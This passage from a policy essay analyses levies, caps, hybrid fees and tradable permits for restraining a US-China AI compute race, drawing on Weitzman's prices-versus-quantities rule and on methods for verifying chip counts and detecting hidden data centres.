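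The estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that concealed state sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though the larger size would be difficult. A hundred thousand H100s use about 130 megawatts, and some naval reactors produce that much, so a state might not need the public grid. Electricity use is also an imperfect signal because factories, universities and cryptocurrency mines draw steady loads of 10 megawatts or more too.

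Sales records are another way to look for hidden chips. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remaining 4.5 million could also be traced. That would leave about a million unaccounted for, which is too many to be reassuring as a limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Chips already reach China through unrecorded sales. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025.

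Tracking new chips is easier because so few firms can make them. If every new chip went from the factory to a monitored site, inspectors would need to search for hidden stock only once, when the agreement began. But they would also need access to China's chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten don't discuss how each country would check the other's enforcement or what would happen after cheating was discovered.

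The evidence on physical searches comes mostly from public sources, and intelligence agencies may do better. They might also rely on human sources. A defector exposed the Soviet biological programme, though only after 17 years, and the chance defection of Saddam's son-in-law revealed much of what Iraq was hiding. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining such clues with records from the suppliers of cooling and power equipment, infrared images and inspections of suspect sites. Each clue makes cheating riskier, but nobody has measured how quickly they would expose an AI project.

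### One rack at a time

Engineers have started to build systems for monitoring known chips. In one method, called recomputation, devices on the network cables record what goes into and out of a group of chips, and inspectors later rerun a random sample of the work to check that it matches what the owner declared. A small sample can be enough. If inspectors rerun one job in 1,000, an owner who hides 1,000 forbidden jobs among the permitted ones has a 37 percent chance of escaping detection, and one who hides 5,000 has less than a 1 percent chance.

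*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes a pilot of such a system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo wants inspectors to confirm only narrow claims, such as that certain chips are not being used for training, without seeing the model or customers' data. The missile sensor of 1987 worked on the same principle. If the method works, it will ease the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. But Amodo sells this kind of engineering, and a rack is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

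Most of the rest has only been proposed. IFP recommended in August 2026 that the United States create shared testing hardware, prize competitions, a data centre that outsiders could fully verify, and a consortium to develop verification. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other side's help. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising mechanisms for checking compliance with limits on research, including a group aimed at covert projects, but they do not yet form a working system.

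Chinese and Western researchers wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* together in November (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They compare approaches based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and say that some mechanisms are more mature than others. Finding arrangements both governments accept will, they say, take further research and testing.

If a treaty began tomorrow, inspectors could probably count most large data centres and check a small part of the activity inside. They might give a government a 32 percent chance of discovering a secret programme within a year, but that is a guess, though a plausible one for a programme with tens of thousands of chips. A 90 percent chance would be much harder to promise.

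### Hiding from the tax collector

A secret data centre also pays no levy. Whether that matters depends on who is hiding it.

A company hides chips to save money, so the prospect of being caught late can still deter it. If it has a 32 percent chance of being caught and must then pay the unpaid levy plus a fine, evasion loses money on average once the fine is a little over twice the levy. It makes little difference whether the tax authority finds the chips in six months or three years, as long as the company still exists and the fine grows with interest. Governments could also collect the levy from the few firms that make the chips, before any buyer can hide them.

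Collecting a levy at the factory would miss the 20.2 million chips already in use and any chips from countries outside the agreement. An annual charge on chips in use would cover both, but tax officials would have to find the chips. A levy can work despite some evasion. If it missed a million of those chips, about 5 percent, it would still raise the cost of the other 95 percent.

A state that hides chips to win a race gains as much from each hidden chip under a levy as under a cap that leads to the same quantity, and a fine that arrives after the race is over won't deter it. Gan's clock therefore applies to a levy too, at least for a state that wants surprise and so won't declare its chips and pay.

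A state can also evade a levy without hiding any chips, by secretly refunding it through defence contracts. In the earlier example of two equal states and a 100 percent levy, the cheating state ends up with twice as many chips as its honest rival. Its treasury pays out about $220 billion in contracts and collects the same amount back through the levy. To prove the refund, inspectors would have to read the state's defence accounts, which few governments would open to a rival. The honest state could see from satellite images and sales records that its rival was buying twice as many chips, but it could not show that this broke the treaty, because a levy lets a state buy as many chips as it is willing to pay for.

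## Which mistake costs more, and can the instruments be combined?

Even if nobody cheats, officials can set a levy or a cap at the wrong level, because both depend on a guess about how badly states want to win. If the guess is wrong, a levy results in the wrong amount of compute. A cap still produces the intended amount, but it may burden the two states far more than anyone expected.

In the contest model, the number of chips a state buys under a levy is proportional to its security stake. Suppose officials estimate each state's stake at $1 trillion and choose a 400 percent levy to hold each to 2 million chips. If the true stake is $10 trillion, each buys 20 million, ten times the target. If it is $100 billion, each buys only 200,000. A cap of 2 million still holds when the stake is $10 trillion, but one more chip is worth $1.25 million to each state instead of the expected $125,000. When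 the stake is $100 billion, the cap has no effect because neither state wants more than 1 million chips.

Whether the wrong quantity or the wrong cost does more damage depends on how fast the danger grows with compute and how fast the cost of restraint grows.

### Weitzman's rule

In 1974 Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, turned that comparison into a formula. Applied to AI, the quantity that officials want to control is restraint, meaning the compute that states go without. Three numbers matter:

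- *B″* is the curvature of the benefits of restraint. It is negative, because each further unit of restraint usually prevents less harm than the last.
- *C″* is the curvature of the costs. It is positive, because each further unit is harder to give up.
- *σ*² (sigma squared) is the variance of the officials' error about the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of restraint.

The advantage of a price over a quantity is then

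Δ = *σ*²(*B″* + *C″*)/(2*C″*²)

A positive Δ favours a levy and a negative one favours a cap.

The formula combines a saving and a loss. Suppose restraint turns out to cost more than officials thought. Under a levy, states respond by restraining themselves less, which saves money when restraint is expensive. The average saving is *σ*²/(2*C″*). But they also miss the target, which causes an average harm of *σ*²|*B″*|/(2*C″*²). Under a cap, states stay on target, so there is neither a saving nor a loss.

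When *σ*² = 4, *B″* = −3 and *C″* = 1, a typical error moves restraint by 2 units. The saving is 2 and the loss is 6, so Δ is −4 and the cap is clearly better. If *C″* is 4 instead, the same error moves restraint by half a unit. The saving is 0.5 and the loss is 0.375, so Δ is +0.125 and the levy is slightly better.

With these values the two instruments tie when *C″* is 3. Above that, the levy's advantage never exceeds 0.17. Below it, the cap's advantage grows without limit as *C″* falls, reaching 20 when *C″* is 0.5. Weitzman cautiously concluded from this asymmetry that planners who do not know the curvatures will often prefer a quantity, because it is better at avoiding very bad mistakes.

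### Insensitive demand is not enough

The formula doesn't support the common argument that a state which barely responds to price needs a cap. When demand is insensitive to price, the cost to a state of giving up each further chip rises steeply, so *C″* is large. The levy then performs slightly better than the cap or about as well, because the state also hardly reacts if the levy is set at the wrong level.

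A levy misses its target by less when demand is less elastic. If a state turns out to be willing to pay ten times as much per chip as officials believed, it buys ten times the target quantity when its elasticity is 1, but only 1.26 times the target when its elasticity is 0.1. In the second case, however, halving purchases would take a price about a thousand times as high. A levy that large would probably fail because it would invite evasion and secret refunds, and imprecision would be a minor problem by comparison.

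That assumes officials know the elasticity. If they think it is 1, they will double the price to halve purchases, but if it is really 0.1, purchases will fall by only 7 percent. Uncertainty about how states will respond is therefore a better argument for a cap than the sceptics' certainty that they won't. Weitzman shows that uncertainty about the response to a price always counts against using one. In the example where the levy beats the cap by 0.125, it loses that advantage if the standard deviation of the response is more than about 58 percent of its expected size.

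The formula assumes that costs rise smoothly, so it doesn't apply to the state that wants a whole $100 billion programme or nothing. Weitzman notes that when costs don't rise smoothly, there may be no price that produces a given quantity, so the case for a cap on such a state still holds.

### How sharply the harm rises

The strongest case for a cap comes from the other curvature, *B″*. If harm jumps at some point, being slightly over is much worse than being slightly under. Weitzman's military example is the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence. An AI race may have points like this, such as the amount of compute at which AI could improve itself without human help. If 2 million chips are safe and 3 million are not, an instrument that might result in 20 million is extremely risky.

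For carbon, by contrast, a price works better than a cap. Jacoby and Ellerman (2002), in *The Safety Valve and Climate Policy*, point out that one year's emissions add very little to the stock already in the air, so each tonne does about the same damage as the last. They would make an exception if emissions were about to push the climate over a threshold. *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* puts the worldwide gain from the best carbon tax at $337 billion, against $69 billion from the best permit scheme. The gap is that large because each tonne does about the same damage, so it is evidence about AI only if each further step in AI development also adds about the same danger.

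A threshold favours a cap only if officials know roughly where it is. Suppose that crossing it would cost $1 trillion, and that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 million and 11 million chips. Each extra chip in that range then has a one in 10 million chance of crossing the threshold, so it adds $100,000 of expected harm. Because this figure is constant, *B″* is zero over the whole range, and a levy of $100,000 per chip beats any cap. If officials could narrow the range to between 2 million and 2.5 million, each chip within it would add $2 million of expected harm, and a cap of 2 million would be the obvious choice.

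Nobody can locate AI's thresholds nearly that precisely, and better algorithms keep moving them. This seems to me a bigger problem for caps than their supporters usually admit. But the uncertainty strengthens the case for a levy less if the harm is much larger. If crossing the threshold cost $1,000 trillion, the same reasoning would call for a levy of $100 million per chip, which is effectively a ban.

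The costs and benefits of restraint may also rise together. States will want compute most when AI looks most powerful, which is probably also when it is most dangerous. A levy would then restrain them least when the danger is greatest. Weitzman notes in a footnote that a positive correlation between marginal costs and marginal benefits strengthens the case for a quantity limit. In the example where the levy is better by 0.125, suppose officials are as unsure about the benefits of restraint as about its costs. Δ then becomes 0.125 minus the correlation, so the cap is better if the correlation is above 0.125.

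Jacoby and Ellerman expect the correlation between costs and damage to be insignificant for climate, because what one country spends on cutting carbon has little to do with the damage from global climate change. For AI, the cost of restraint and the damage both depend on how capable the models become. A substantial correlation is therefore likely, and it favours a cap even if nobody knows where the threshold lies.

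### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes a single regulator who can enforce any decision and producers whose costs do not depend on one another. A race between two states meets none of these conditions.

*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) relaxes the assumption of a single regulator. When several jurisdictions act strategically, each should still choose its instrument by the original formula, using the slopes of its own benefits and costs. But this result requires the jurisdictions' uncertainties to be independent, and an AI breakthrough would raise the stakes for the United States and China at the same time, so their uncertainties would be correlated.

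A levy also does better when there are many producers with unrelated costs, because a common price leaves the cuts to whoever can make them cheaply. In the example where the cap beats the levy by 4, the cap's advantage shrinks to 1 with two independent producers and disappears with three. Two governments whose fears rise and fall together are much closer to a single producer, so a levy loses an advantage that it has in climate policy, where there are thousands of emitters in different industries.

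Rivalry weakens the levy further. In the formula, the money that producers save by adjusting to a price is a gain for everyone. But when a state buys more compute because it cares more about winning, part of its gain is its rival's loss. If *ψ* is the rivalry coefficient from the linear security formula, the two states together keep only 1 − *ψ* of the saving. This extends Weitzman's rule beyond what he claims. In the example where the levy does better by 0.125, the cap does better once *ψ* exceeds 0.25.

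The same reasoning makes a cap that is too tight less wasteful than it looks. Even if each state would pay $1.25 million for one more chip, a million more chips on each side would leave both with the same odds of winning. The two states together give up only the chips' other uses, such as running hospital software or designing drugs.

The main danger of a cap that is too tight is that countries will be tempted to break it. The temptation to cheat grows with the stake under a cap but not under a levy. A mistake about cost counts only as waste in the formula, but it could end the treaty.

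Weitzman discusses enforcement briefly, and one of his points favors a cap. An activity is sometimes hard to measure on a continuous scale but easy to check with a pass-or-fail test. Inspectors might find it easier to confirm that a building is not training a model at all than to add up every hour of computing inside it, as a levy on use would require.

### A cap with a fee for exceeding it

Some economists propose combining the two instruments. Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, proposed what climate economists later called a safety valve. Officials hand out permits up to a cap and sell unlimited extra permits at a price fixed in advance. *A Safety Valve for Emissions Trading* (2009) notes that a pure tax and pure permit trading are special cases of this design. It is a tax if officials hand out no free permits, and a cap if the price of extra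 permits is too high for anyone to pay. The best hybrid therefore does at least as well as the better of the two alone, though for carbon, *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* finds it only slightly better than the best tax.

A hybrid works like a cap if the fee for exceeding the limit is high, and like a tax if the fee is low. Jacoby and Ellerman give an example of each. The American acid rain programme charged $2,000 for each excess ton of sulphur dioxide, far above the expected cost of cutting it, so the limit almost always held. Denmark capped emissions from its power stations about 30 percent below their average for 1994 to 1998, but charged only 40 kroner (about $5) for each tonne of carbon dioxide above the cap. Producers could easily afford that, so the scheme worked as a tax with some exemptions.

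The table applies the idea to the contest model. The target is 2 million chips for each state, and officials expect a stake of $1 trillion. The hybrid charges $200,000 for every chip above the cap.

| True stake of each state | Chips under a 400% levy | Chips under a cap | Chips under a cap with a fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 200,000 | 1 million | 1 million |
| $1 trillion | 2 million | 2 million | 2 million |
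| $2 trillion | 4 million | 2 million | 2.2 million |
| $10 trillion | 20 million | 2 million | 11.1 million |

The hybrid does nearly as well as the cap if officials misjudge the stake by a factor of two. If they misjudge it by a factor of ten, the hybrid lets through about half as much as the levy does. It also limits the reward for secrecy, because hiding a chip saves a state at most the $200,000 it could pay to hold the chip openly.

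The excess is also visible. Suppose one state becomes alarmed and its stake doubles to $2 trillion while its rival's stays at $1 trillion. The alarmed state would declare about 216,000 extra chips and pay $43 billion for them. Its rival would learn that something had changed but, in the model, would still find it too expensive to follow.

That visibility is lost if the state pays the fee to itself, as it is with a refunded levy. One remedy would be to pay the fee to the rival, which loses $125,000 in expected winnings from the first excess chip and would receive $200,000. If both states exceeded the cap by the same amount, their payments would cancel, but each would still owe the full fee for its next chip. However, a frightened government seems unlikely to send its rival billions of dollars. Jacoby and Ellerman describe a similar "compliance penalty" that researchers proposed for the Kyoto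 Protocol, perhaps $50 per ton of carbon, which would have funded later emission cuts.

The more basic weakness is that a determined state can lawfully exceed the cap by paying the fee. Morgenstern (2004), in *Climate Policy Instruments*, writes that the strongest argument against a safety valve is probably the concern that extra permits weaken the environmental target. He answers that the realistic alternative may be a weak policy or none, and that the fee can rise, typically by 3 to 7 percent a year above inflation. His first answer applies to AI too, since a government that would refuse a hard cap might accept one it could pay to exceed. The second does not, because in the contest model the fee has to rise in proportion to the stake, and a state's stake could double in a week.

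Murray, Newell and Pizer (2008), in *Balancing Cost and Emissions Certainty*, suggest limiting how many extra permits can be bought for the fee, which they call an allowance reserve. An AI treaty could sell each state up to 200,000 extra chips. A nervous government could then openly buy more chips to reassure itself, and its rival would know the most it could face. Above the reserve, the treaty is an ordinary cap again, with the same reward for cheating. It would also need a response to a state that neither stays within its limit nor pays. Jacoby and Ellerman compare such a scheme to parking fines, which most people pay, while anyone who refuses faces a harsher penalty. Great powers have no obvious equivalent of that harsher penalty to use against each other.

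### Permits that companies can trade

Officials who cap compute also have to decide which companies may use it. Tradable permits keep the total fixed but leave that decision to a market, where companies that can do without their permits sell them to companies that can't.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026) designed such a system for AI in *AI Cap-and-Trade* to reduce emissions and help academics and small companies compete, not to slow the race. Each company receives free electricity permits based on how much computing it does and an efficiency benchmark. An efficient company needs fewer permits than it gets and can sell the rest. The permits are free because companies might otherwise move abroad to avoid buying them.

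Their model describes a company that uses *x* operations. More operations improve its AI, but with diminishing returns, and each costs *a*. With a permit price of *b* per operation, the company chooses

*x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k* + 1))

where *k* measures how quickly extra computing improves the AI. If *k* is 1 and *a* is 0.01, the company uses 10 units without the system. At a permit price of 0.01 it uses 7.1.

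The formula does not include the number of permits the company receives, so the company uses 7.1 units whether it starts with 5 units of permits and buys 2.1 more or starts with 20 and sells 12.9. Bornstein and Bedi fix the permit price in advance, so their model is in effect a model of a levy. In a working market, the price would rise until total use matched the total number of permits.

The design would not restrain a race even then. It covers only inference, the running of finished models for customers, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on all computing would be harsh and damage leading research. But a government worried about dangerous AI wants to limit training. The permits also grow with a company's output, and a company that halves the electricity used per operation can do twice as much with the same permits. Total computing could therefore rise every year without any company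 breaking the rules. These limitations are consistent with Bornstein and Bedi's aims, and they acknowledge the view that national security requires unimpeded AI development.

A treaty for restraint would need a fixed total that includes training, and would have to settle whether the states could trade permits with each other. Suppose two states hold 2 million permits each, and one values victory at $1 trillion while the other values it at $300 billion. Moving one permit shifts the chance of winning by one in 4 million, which is worth $250,000 to the first state and $75,000 to the second, so any price between those figures suits both. These values stay the same for every permit, so they trade until the first state holds all 4 million. The second state gives up its chance of winning and receives at least $150 billion. If both states valued victory equally, they would not trade.

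Real governments would surely refuse to sell their security this way, and the model ignores every other use of the chips. But it shows why the usual argument for trading does not carry over from carbon, where it makes no difference who emits a tonne. Williams's *Prices vs Quantities vs Tradable Quantities* finds more generally that fixed quotas can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes, and that tradable quotas are never the best instrument when the goods are complements. American and Chinese restraint look like complements, since each is worth more to the world if the other side holds back too.

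Trading permits within each country avoids this problem. Officials would not have to choose which companies get chips, the step where a cap wastes the most, and the permit price would show how badly companies wanted more. If the price of an American permit rose tenfold in a month, Beijing would have reason to ask why. But the two governments would still have to negotiate the ratio between their caps, and a company would save the price of a permit on each chip it hid.

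The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a version of this, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo. Countries would use cap-and-trade in compute to limit growth to one doubling a year, and the proceeds would pay for a citizens' dividend once most people have lost their jobs. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, also include state-issued permits for compute and robots in their survey of ways to share the gains from automation. They expect nearly all income to eventually go to the owners of such hardware, so the permits could raise very large sums.

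In the contest model, a government raises more revenue by issuing fewer permits, so the desire for revenue favors a tighter cap. With stakes of $1 trillion, a cap of 5 million chips makes each permit worth $25,000 and raises $125 billion, while a cap of 2 million makes each worth $100,000 and raises $200 billion. This holds when the elasticity of demand is 1 or less. If the elasticity is higher, a government that depends on the money will eventually want to sell more permits.

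### A levy collected from the chip makers

Collecting a levy from the few firms that make the chips would prevent most evasion by companies, but it would miss chips already in use and chips from countries outside the agreement.

A levy on chips could also make refunds more visible if a country outside the rivalry collected it. But factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Beijing is very unlikely to let Taipei collect the levy. China is also building its own chip industry, and a high levy on foreign chips would speed that up unless Beijing charged the same on Chinese chips.

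Sastry and colleagues call the supply chain highly inelastic, meaning that makers can't quickly change how much they produce. This slows the effect of any levy, wherever governments collect it. Suppose buyers have an elasticity of 1 and governments impose a 100 percent levy:

| How makers respond when their price falls 1% | Price buyers pay | Chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| Output falls 0.1% | Up 7% | Down 6% |
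| Output falls 1% | Up 41% | Down 29% |
| Output falls until the price recovers | Up 100% | Down 50% |

In the first year or two, chipmakers would absorb nearly all of the levy by lowering their prices, and buyers would get almost as many chips as before. The levy would have its full effect only when companies built fewer factories, which is a serious drawback in a race that might be over within a few years. A production quota on the same few factories would work at once, and officials would need the same access to enforce it. So the concentration of chip making, which people often cite in favour of a levy, helps a cap at least as much.

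The levy's remaining advantage is legal. Faivre and Cen point out that tax authorities already know how to assess, collect and audit, and that Congress can pass major tax bills with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. An American president might therefore get a levy matching China's through Congress even when no arms control treaty could pass.

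### A levy that pays the inspectors

A small levy could support a cap even if it isn't meant to slow anyone down. One of Faivre and Cen's three reasons for taxing AI is to pay for oversight, because governments lack the money and struggle to compete with companies for skilled people.

The sums needed look modest. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that the first verification hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. A 1 percent levy on the almost $1 trillion the world is spending on data centres this year would raise nearly $10 billion. The levy on a $25,000 chip would be $250, so few companies would cancel a purchase over it, and a state would have little reason to refund it.

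A charge on new chips would bring in less revenue just when a cap began to hold. A yearly charge on chips in use would be steadier. At $250 each, today's 20.2 million frontier chips would bring in about $5 billion a year. The payments would also create a register of chips. If factories had shipped 3 million chips to a country and owners there had paid the charge on 2.6 million, inspectors would know to look for the other 400,000.

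Of the four combinations, this one requires the least from a levy, and I think it is the most likely to work. Officials don't have to estimate the stake or the elasticity, and the levy funds the weakest part of a cap. But money can't make inspections less revealing to a rival. A state that hides its chips would also not pay the charge on them, so the register would be least complete where the danger was greatest.
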